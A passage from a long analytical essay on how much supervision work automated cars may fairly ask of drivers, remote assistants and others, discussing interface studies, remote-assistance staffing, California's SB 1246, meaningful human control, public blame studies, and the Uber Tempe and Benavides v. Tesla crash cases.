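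The drivers also tended not to check the traffic behind them. When a car was approaching, only 6 of the 27 drivers whose eye movements the researchers could analyse looked in the rear-view mirror before approving. The driver behind the van could likewise be looking ahead and miss a motorcyclist overtaking the queue.

Better design would help with some of this. The car can stop further back from the van, which widens the driver's view. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen et al. gave 27 people in a simulated Level 4 car a "Sneak Peek" control that moved the car sideways so they could see past the vehicle ahead before deciding. The design of the approval button also matters. In the overtaking experiment, half the drivers clicked once to approve and again to cancel, while the others held the button down and cancelled by letting go. Those who let go cancelled after a median of 0.12 seconds,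 against 2.04 seconds for a second click. Only eight people contributed to that comparison, but it makes sense that a startled person would release a button faster than they would find and press it again.

The car should still check the oncoming lane itself as it edges out, and pull back if something is coming. If it cannot do that, only the driver's click prevents a head-on crash, and the experiment gives little reason to rely on the click.

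### Telling the car what it is looking at

A safer question for the driver behind the van would be "Is this van parked?" She can answer it from her seat, and the car remains responsible for finding a gap in the traffic.

*Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system along these lines. If software that predicts whether pedestrians will cross treats every doubtful pedestrian as about to cross, the car keeps braking for people who are only checking their phones. If the software is less cautious, the car will sometimes fail to stop for somebody who steps out. This system takes the cautious option and asks the person in the car to remove the false alarms. She never has to spot a pedestrian the sensors have missed, a job Level 2 drivers do badly.

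They tested it on 18 people who played Tetris in a simulated car. When the car could not tell what a pedestrian meant to do, it gave them six seconds to answer before it began to brake. People who answered by touching the pedestrian on a screen got the right result in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 89 per cent for those who overrode the braking with the accelerator pedal and 79 per cent for those who used a button on the steering wheel. People found the touchscreen less work than the pedal, though it was hardly more accurate.

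Some of the errors could have harmed pedestrians. When a pedestrian wanted to cross, the car failed to stop in 4 of 53 cases with the touchscreen and 8 of 53 with the button. The researchers had left out the emergency braking that they think such a car must have, and some participants found it hard to read the intentions of animated pedestrians, so people might do better with real ones. Still, a system like this protects against a driver who doesn't answer, but not against one who confidently gives a wrong answer, which removes a precaution that the car would otherwise have taken.

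How the car asks the question also matters. *Crosswalk Cooperation* (2020) explores asking passengers about pedestrians through their phones, because they will probably be using them anyway. They would notice the question quickly, but they could also answer it without looking up. If the car uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, it could reject an answer from a driver who has not looked at the street.

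Studies cited in *Development of an Immersive Simulation Platform* found that pedestrians look for eye contact with the driver, and that a wave or a flash of the headlights affects whether they cross and how safe they feel. The driver behind the van could wave a waiting pedestrian across. But she would in effect be promising that the car will stay where it is, and she can't promise that if the software might find a gap and pull out. Makers should expect drivers to wave only if there is a simple way to hold the car still, such as keeping a foot on the brake.

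### Giving commands and sharing the wheel

Some engineers would involve the driver throughout the trip. In Conduct-by-Wire, a German research concept for manoeuvre-based control, she gives commands such as "change lane" or "turn right" and the car carries them out. She would tell the car to pass the van ahead without waiting for a prompt. She does none of the steering, but as Kuribayashi and colleagues point out, she has to perceive all the surrounding risks quickly and accurately before each command. Perceiving those risks is most of what makes driving difficult.

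In shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time. The driver feels the automation's force through the wheel, and the automation senses the driver's. An early version, H-mode, is named after the relation between a horse and its rider. If the car began to swing out round the van, the driver would feel the wheel turn and could resist it.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with *traded control*, in which the automation gives way completely once the driver turns the wheel hard enough. Twenty-four people in a simulator repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 kilometres per hour. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger margin from a collision.

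Part of the faster reaction may come from how the researchers measured it, because a driver who simply holds the wheel steady is already resisting the car's turn. That resistance is still useful, whether or not she has noticed the motorcycle. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also felt more in control in trials where they reacted more slowly, so a driver's sense of control may be a poor guide to how well she is doing.

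George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary, since all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The participants also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed every couple of minutes. A driver whose automation has worked reliably for a year may hold the wheel much more loosely. Shared control also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it is a way to improve Level 2 supervision but doesn't help someone who wants to read while the car drives.

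### Who decides to cross the line

The solid line adds a moral problem that better visibility would not solve, because the driver is asked to authorise something that may be illegal.

In the experiment with the broken-down car, a third of the trials offered only manoeuvres that broke traffic rules, usually because a sign closed the side road. The researchers had warned participants that this might happen and offered a prize that depended partly on avoiding violations, but 10 of the 32 still accepted an unlawful proposal at least once, in 19 of 128 trials. Three of them said they had trouble understanding the sign. The others may have assumed that a car would not suggest something forbidden.

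Experts don't agree on what the car should do either. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 specialists an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger would arrive on time for an important meeting if the car kept up its speed. Several thought the car should cross the line, because staying behind would frustrate other drivers and could make the cyclist nervous. Only one, the group's sole legal specialist, said explicitly that it should stay behind. Another believed that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour in this situation.

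The interviews mainly asked for predictions, so they are weak evidence of what most experts would recommend. But five experts expected the person in the car to take over and cross the line manually. If they are right, a car that strictly obeys the line will leave the crossing to an impatient human rather than prevent it.

That is a reason to let the car steer while the driver decides. But it would be fair to hold her responsible only if she knows the manoeuvre is illegal, can see whether it is safe, and can refuse without being stuck behind the van indefinitely. Displaying "Pass the van?" without mentioning the line meets none of these conditions. The maker would benefit from a car that copes smoothly with city traffic, while its customers would have to pay the fines.

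It would be better for legislators to decide when any vehicle may cross a solid line to pass an obstruction. Makers could then program that exception openly, and the driver would only have to supply facts about the van. British law already treats a car as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, according to *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official notes to the Automated Vehicles Act. But tolerating occasional infractions is different from allowing a maker to plan them. A later section covers who is liable when the driver has approved an infraction.

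### How often the car may ask

Questions that are no burden one at a time, like the one about the van, can add up. If a commuter's car asks five questions on each trip, and she makes two trips a day for 220 days a year, she will face 2,200 questions. If "yes" is the right answer 99 per cent of the time, the 22 questions for which it is wrong will be scattered among 2,178 for which it is right. The drivers in the overtaking experiment became careless after about a dozen.

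Researchers are still working out when a car should interrupt the driver. *When2Talk* (2026) asks participants whether each message was useful, whether it needlessly disrupted what they were doing, and when the car should wait or stay silent. For questions like the one about the van, annoyance matters less than the fact that each unnecessary question makes the driver less likely to think about the next one. A car should ask only if the answer could change what it does and the driver is in a better position than the car to know it.

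Walch and colleagues suggest that the car could learn drivers' preferences and ask less often. This would work well for choosing a route, or for deciding whether to wait or take a detour. It would be dangerous for crossing a solid line, because the car would treat a "yes" given on an empty street as permission to cross in traffic the driver has never seen.

### Checks before departure

Drivers can help most easily before the car moves. A driver can wipe mud off a camera, check the forecast, or choose the ring road because delivery vans fill the high street every morning. These tasks don't require fast reactions, and she does them while fully alert. They are among the fairest duties a driver could have, judged by whether she is able to perform them.

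Van Nes and colleagues describe the driver and the automation as each having a *fitness* to drive, which can change during a trip. Rain or worn lane markings reduce the automation's fitness, while tiredness or a text message reduces the driver's. At least one must be fit at all times, and if neither is, the vehicle has to come to a safe stop. They would prefer to predict this situation and prevent it, for example by using knowledge of weather and sensors to tell drivers in advance when the automation will become unavailable.

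Such a forecast would make some duties much clearer. Suppose the car reports before departure that it can handle the first forty minutes, but that heavy rain will probably require the driver to take over after that. If she has been drinking, she knows she should not set off, even though the car could manage the first part alone. If she goes anyway, she is at fault in the same way as a driver who chooses to supervise a car after a night shift.

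A driver can check only what she can see and understand. She can find dirt on a lens, but not a radar that a minor bump has misaligned, and NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility suggests that she may not know when fog is too thick for the software. The car should therefore test its own sensors and refuse to engage the automation if they fail. It is then reasonable to require the driver to clean the camera when the car warns her, and not to try to bypass the warning. She cannot follow an instruction in the manual to "ensure that all sensors are working", because only the maker can test that.

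## Who else could do the work

Others besides the driver could help the car stuck behind the delivery van. Someone at a desk could guide it, the maker could write software that recognises parked vans, or the city could give vans somewhere else to stop. What we may fairly ask of the driver depends partly on these alternatives. A burden that is reasonable when nobody else can bear it is hard to defend if a carmaker could remove it at modest cost.

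### Cars that need no help

The maker is often in the best position to prevent a mistake, because a software correction fixes it in every car. A driver who learns that her car runs a particular red light can stop only her own car from doing so. A car that needs no help can also carry the blind and disabled people whom a duty to intervene excludes.

Robotaxis have shown that fully self-driving cars are possible in selected cities, but supervised cars may not be the way to get them. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) reports that Waymo calls the plan of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it competes with Tesla, which is following that plan. But if Waymo is right, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that a duty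 to intervene lets the technology develop in stages is much weaker.

Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, so in a town without robotaxis the realistic choice is still between driving and supervising an automated car. But on roads where driverless cars already work well, carmakers have a weaker excuse for relying on customers to catch errors.

### Paid operators in the car

A company could also put an employee in the driving seat. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Tesla's robotaxi service has used in-car drivers as well as remote operators. An employer can select people who are good at the job, train them on the system's known faults and relieve them every half hour.

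Neither training nor pay eliminates the vigilance decrement, which also affected military radar operators. An operator whose employer leaves her alone in the car for a whole night shift is in little better a position than a car owner, and she may be less free to refuse the task. The test driver in Tempe was prosecuted after a fatal crash, as the next section explains. Employing one operator per car also costs about as much as employing a taxi driver, so companies have a strong incentive to move the work elsewhere.

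### How remote assistance works

Most of that work has moved to remote assistants. When a Waymo car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends an assistant a specific question, and the software decides whether to use the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so they do not have to stay alert through long waits for a rare error, as supervising drivers struggle to do.

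Assistants also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Remote driving is a different job. Tesla lets its remote staff take control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour but had done so only in training.

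In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Together they worked about 11,760 hours a week, while the cars gave 400,000 rides. That leaves at most about 106 seconds of human attention per ride, which is too little for assistants to steer the cars for whole trips. It would allow a short question on every ride, or a much longer intervention on one ride in ten.

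### How many cars one person can help

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models a more demanding kind of remote work, in which supervisors take control of automated cars that are joining a motorway. As a car approaches, its computer works out whether the car and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merging point within a few seconds if they accelerated as hard as possible. If so, the car calls a supervisor, who drives until the merge is over.

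The supervisor has to be free at once, because the car cannot wait. Suppose there are *k* supervisors, and *a* is the average number who would be busy if there were always enough of them. Then:

*share of requests that find nobody free = (aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)*

Suppose 3,000 cars each need one minute of help every hour, which would keep 50 people busy on average. With 70 people on duty, only about one request in 730 would come when nobody is free. On an unusual day when the cars need help twice as often, all 70 would be busy for nearly a third of requests.

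Hickert and colleagues found that cooperation between cars can help more than hiring more supervisors. Automated cars already on the motorway can slow down to open a gap, so the merging car doesn't need a supervisor. When 30 per cent of vehicles are automated, a team of supervisors that covers just over 90 per cent of requests without cooperation covers 99.9999 per cent with it. These percentages measure how often a supervisor is available and don't account for crashes that a supervisor might cause.

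They also estimate how many cars one person could supervise if every merge needed supervision. An average motorway trip of 15 miles at 50 miles per hour takes 18 minutes, and a merge takes up to one minute of a supervisor's time, so one supervisor could serve 18 cars. Because only about a third of American driving is on motorways, the figure for all cars rises to about 52. But these estimates assume that supervisors are never idle. By the formula above, a team of 50 with exactly enough work to fill its time would miss about one request in ten.

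The model covers only merging, and it allows a supervisor five to eight seconds to take control safely. The supervisor faces much the same takeover problem as a driver, but sees the road on a screen and cannot feel the car move. Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is easier to defend because its assistants answer questions, often while the car is stopped.

### What the Markey inquiry found

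In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports their answers, in which all seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

Tesla called the information a trade secret, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies withhold it because it would reveal how limited their systems are. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a team is large enough or how fast its workload is growing.

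Markey's staff also asked about the delay in the connection between car and assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters much more when someone is steering it remotely than when they are telling a stationary car whether a van is parked. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

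The report also criticises Waymo for employing assistants abroad who hold driving licences from the country they work in instead of American ones. Knowing the rules where the car is driving matters, but the report's main example of a bad answer is poor evidence for this complaint. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB, the assistant was in Michigan, and since Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driving licence, this one very probably had an American one.

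The case is better evidence against another claim that all seven companies made to Markey, that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggestion to pull out if its sensors detect an oncoming car. But the Waymo car sent its question about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Like the system that asked drivers about pedestrians, remote assistance offers little protection against a confident wrong answer.

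Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### California's SB 1246

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped robotaxis across the city. The union that sponsored SB 1246, a California bill on automated vehicles, counted more than 1,500 stoppages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records the union's claims that cars blocked fire engines and ambulances and that some emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said that a surge of requests had overwhelmed its remote team. Hickert and colleagues' formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a power cut can make thousands of cars request help at once.

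Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The legislature had weakened it considerably since March.

| Subject | March 2026 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be in the United States with a licence valid in California | Remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians | Remote drivers |
| Remote capacity | At least one remote worker for every three passenger cars | Enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions |
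| Technicians who go to stranded cars | On the scene within 10 minutes | Sent immediately, with guidelines on reasonable arrival times to follow |

For a fleet of 3,000 cars, the March ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same rules on remote drivers and remote assistants despite their very different jobs. The distinction is sound, and a June version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), defined a remote driver as someone who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time, and a remote assistant as someone who gives information, advice or revised goals.

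The law's licence rule covers a job that Waymo says it has never used on American roads, but not the job in which an assistant gave the wrong answer about the bus. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists quarterly reports on crashes, obstructions and emergencies, but no count of the routine questions assistants answer.

A California law requires makers of autonomous vehicles to send technicians who can move or tow a stranded car. It also lets local governments seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

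### Whether the problem has only moved

Using remote assistants removes part of the problem. An assistant is awake, sitting at a desk and expecting questions, whereas a driver may be reading or half asleep. If the car is standing still, the assistant has no deadline for answering. An employer can also test assistants with questions it knows the answers to and retrain those who get them wrong, which no carmaker can do with its customers.

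Habit is probably a bigger danger for assistants than for drivers. If each of Waymo's rides in February had produced one question, an assistant would have answered about 270 in an eight-hour shift and passed the commuter's 2,200 a year within nine shifts. Assistants are trained and have no other task, so they may resist habit better than the drivers in the overtaking experiment did, but only the companies know the assistants' error rates.

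Some of the work also falls on people who never agreed to do it. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for a league of California cities before the bill passed, Conklin (2026) pointed out that companies did not have to send anyone to a stranded car, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with it. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers that it saw "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. A firefighter who has to move a robotaxi to reach a burning house is helping an automated car, though she is less trained for it than the assistant and has less choice about it than the owner.

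### Who is in control when nobody steers

If the software drives, an assistant in another country advises it and the passenger reads a book, it is tempting to say that nobody is in control. The theory of *meaningful human control* is an attempt to show how somebody could be. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might approve strikes without the time or information to judge them. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory in 2018. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, apply it to cars. It has two conditions:

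- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and its behaviour changes when those reasons do.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, is capable of the role, and knows that he or she may have to answer for what happens.

The "system" includes drivers, engineers, regulators and traffic rules as well as the car. A car that stops at a zebra crossing while its passenger sleeps can meet both conditions, because it responds to the pedestrian's reason for crossing and the legislature's reason for giving pedestrians priority, and a competent engineer may be ready to answer for how it does so. A Level 2 driver with both hands on the wheel may fail the tracing condition if she cannot keep watch for an hour or doesn't know what the sensors miss. On this theory, as in the argument from "ought implies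 can", giving someone a role does not make her able to perform it.

Giulio Mecacci, Simeon Calvert and Santoni de Sio used the theory to respond to Nyholm and Smids. They accept that the driver should help, but only if no other arrangement would meet the two conditions better. In their example of a zebra crossing, the pedestrian ranks lowest, followed by the people in the vehicles, the designers and, at the top, the road authority. The car should respond to the lowest-ranked person whose reasons are compatible with those of everyone above. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the car stops, even if its driver wants to keep going. If someone stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, the driver may choose to honk or steer carefully round them, but the car will not hit them. People stay in control throughout, although the driver rarely has to do anything.

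Some philosophers doubt that we need such a theory. It is meant to prevent *responsibility gaps*, harms that nobody can properly answer for, but Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots, argued that what matters most is whether a technology distributes risk fairly. A company could have an engineer who answers for every crash and still put most of the danger on cyclists.

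The zebra crossing also shows how much the software must do under this theory. A person who lingers there may be a prankster, or may be frightened or lost, and the software has to tell which. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that the theory does not settle whose values should prevail when lawful aims conflict. The theory also stretches the word "control", since an engineer who wrote the braking software cannot stop the car while it is on the road. Defenders reply that they mean responsiveness to human reasons rather than the power to intervene. That definition is legitimate, but a cyclist in front of the car still needs the brakes to work, whoever is answerable for them.

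The tracing condition is still a useful test of any plan to move work away from the driver. For example, an assistant who answers "No" to a question about a school bus meets the condition only if she understands what the car will do with her answer. A later section covers attempts to measure whether drivers meet it.

### Changing the road, and Vision Zero

Road authorities can make everyone's job easier by lowering speed limits and changing road layouts. A driver who takes a second and a half to start braking needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only about 17 from 30. Loading bays would keep the delivery van out of the lane, and separate cycle paths would reduce the number of cyclists whose movements the software must predict. However, Hickert and colleagues cite simulations in which lanes reserved for automated cars improved traffic flow but made the road less safe.

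Rules can also shift the burden onto people outside the car, for instance by requiring pedestrians to carry devices that warn them of traffic. A European Commission expert group argued in 2020 that automated cars should adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, not the reverse. This seems right, since pedestrians gain little from a stranger's automated car and had no say in its purchase.

Sweden has the best-known policy on how to divide such work. In 1997 its parliament adopted *Vision Zero*, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Under this policy, those who design the road system, including road authorities and carmakers, are ultimately responsible for its safety. Road users must follow the rules, but if they fail to because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, and people may be hurt as a result, the designers must take further measures.

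Vision Zero therefore allows designers to give drivers duties, but not to rely on drivers as the last safeguard. Explaining the system's limits did not prevent the crashes in the Volvo experiment. A carmaker that followed Vision Zero would have to respond to such a result by improving the braking, lowering the speed at which the system works or withdrawing the system, rather than by adding another warning to the manual. The policy gives little reason to object to asking the driver whether a van is parked, provided that the car checks the oncoming lane itself, because the worst likely result is then a delay.

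One could argue that Vision Zero favours new duties for drivers, since it aims at no deaths and a supervising driver might prevent a few. It does support keeping her on watch as extra protection while the car still makes dangerous errors. But her presence would not justify approving a car that is unsafe when her attention lapses, because the designers know in advance that some drivers' attention will. Nor does Vision Zero excuse a driver who watches a film instead of the road. It sets out who must make the roads safer, not who is liable for a crash, and Swedish courts still convict careless drivers.

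## Who is blamed and who pays when the driver fails to help

Who was at fault for a crash and who should pay for the injuries are separate questions, since an insurer can pay without having done anything wrong. But courts, newspapers and carmakers often answer both by asking whether the driver should have prevented the crash. They are likely to get both answers wrong if ordinary people cannot do the task the driver was given.

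### What the public thinks of a driver who reacts too late

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people consider a driver's ability when they assign blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five short stories about Robyn, whose partly automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then meets a situation it cannot handle and tells Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn is paying full attention. In the others, Robyn is looking for a podcast, reading news on the car's screen, thinking briefly about dinner, or daydreaming about a holiday.

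Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. Twelve people failed attention checks, which left 238.

The participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to help. The researchers' statistical model implies average ratings for awareness of about 81 for the attentive Robyn and 34 for the distracted one, and for ability of about 75 and 41. Yet participants held the distracted Robyn more responsible than the attentive one, and those who thought Robyn less able did not blame Robyn less. The model put the manufacturer about 56 points below Robyn and the car about 65 below. Blame did not shift towards either of them when Robyn was distracted.

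Some of this blame is defensible. Someone who reads the news while supervising a car has made herself less able to respond, and participants may have blamed Robyn for that choice. Many of them argued that drivers agree to supervise such a car when they buy or use it. Blaming Robyn for a choice is harder to defend when her mind wanders, but participants blamed her about as much for daydreaming as for reading or looking for a podcast. They gave similar reasons in both cases, so they may not have noticed that daydreaming was different. The study could also have missed a difference in blame of up to ten points.

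Even the attentive Robyn got most of the blame, for failing to act on a request that came with no time budget. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing an impossible duty. But participants rated that Robyn as fairly able to take control, so they may have been too optimistic about what a driver can do in an instant. If so, better information might change their minds. About four in five of them never or rarely drove a partly automated car, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them what researchers know about supervising one. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed Robyn less.

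### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examines how people divide blame between a human and a machine that share the driving. In each story, one drives while the other monitors and can override, and the car kills a pedestrian. In some stories, the monitor overrides a safe course and swerves into the pedestrian, while in others the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the monitor fails to intervene.

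Participants blamed a human who made the only mistake about as much as a machine that did. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in a study of 786 people and 13 in another of 382. They also blamed the machine less than they would have if it had been driving alone. When a fully automated car hit a pedestrian, they rated the blame on the car and its maker at about 76, but they rated it at 60 when a human was supervising, although the software had made the same mistake.

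A supervisor can therefore shield a manufacturer from blame just by being there. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a belief that people drive better does not explain the result. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Still, Beckers and colleagues cite several other surveys in which people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, so the general pattern is fairly well supported.

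Awad and colleagues saw a similar tendency to blame the driver after the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, when a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Nobody found evidence for it. The researchers worry that juries with the same tendency will be too lenient with carmakers over faulty software, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits.

### Matching responsibility to ability

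The engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues argued in 2012 that ability and responsibility should be in balance. Beckers and colleagues take this to mean that a person's responsibility should be no greater than their ability to control the outcome. In many of the ratings for the distracted Robyn, responsibility far exceeds ability.

This rule is sensible for designers. If automation makes a driver less able to respond, the designer should expect less of her and more of the car. When the rule is used to assign blame, it must also count the driver's earlier choices, or it would excuse drunk drivers. Forty points of ability and forty points of responsibility measure different things, so the numbers should be compared with care. Beckers and colleagues offer the diagonal only as a qualitative guide.

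The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the person nearest to an automated system is blamed for its failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

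The metaphor helps explain why a company might benefit from a supervisor who can do little to prevent crashes. But to establish that a particular person is a scapegoat, we also need to know what that person could have done.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor it and intervene if necessary.

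The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the trade magazine ISHN. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until little more than a second was left. Uber had set emergency braking to stay off while the software was driving, to prevent erratic stops. The company relied on the operator to brake but had not designed the system to alert her.

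Police found that Vasquez had been streaming a television talent show and had looked down 166 times, for nearly a third of the last 22 minutes before the crash. She told investigators she had been checking the system's messages on the centre console. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking towards her phone, and gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes at Uber, including poor oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and some employees had warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert.

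Prosecutors in one Arizona county found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors in another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez's case is a weak example of an impossible duty, because she could have left her phone alone. Prolonged monotony doesn't explain much either, since she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If she was reading messages on the console, as she said, she would have had a better excuse, because nobody can do that and watch the road at once. It would then matter whether Uber had told her to do both, which people at the company disputed.

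No trial established that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. The police chief first suggested that the crash was unavoidable and faulted Herzberg for crossing there, but her department later called the crash "entirely avoidable". Vasquez's plea to endangerment fits the argument about defamation fairly well, because it truthfully records that she put others at risk, but not that her inattention killed someone.

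The case is better evidence for Elish's idea. Uber made an operator's lapse far more dangerous when it chose to disable the braking, leave out the alert and remove the second person, yet only the operator was prosecuted. She deserved blame, but probably received too much of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case in Florida divided responsibility differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's limit of 45 miles per hour on such roads, and was travelling at 62 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

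McGee testified that nothing had prevented him from acting, according to a pre-trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). If he had been watching, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job, but he believed that it would brake for a parked car.

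According to the same ruling, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but gave no warning of them and didn't brake. The manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on on this road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on that trip. He often got round the lockouts by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive.

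In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than repay a loss. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*.

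Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla again urged the court to throw the verdict out, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla also says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

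The verdict supports the view that a driver's fault does not cancel the maker's duty to plan for drivers who stop watching. It does not support the broader claim that ordinary people cannot supervise a car, because McGee was hardly supervising. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom took a similar view before the trial. She said McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The jurors held both McGee and Tesla responsible but assigned McGee twice as much of the responsibility, much as Awad and colleagues' surveys would suggest.

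The result also depended on who was suing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). If McGee had been the one suing, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most American states, which bar people from recovering damages when they are mainly to blame for their own injuries. A carmaker can therefore owe nothing even when its car is found defective. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

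### The manufacturers' case that drivers were warned

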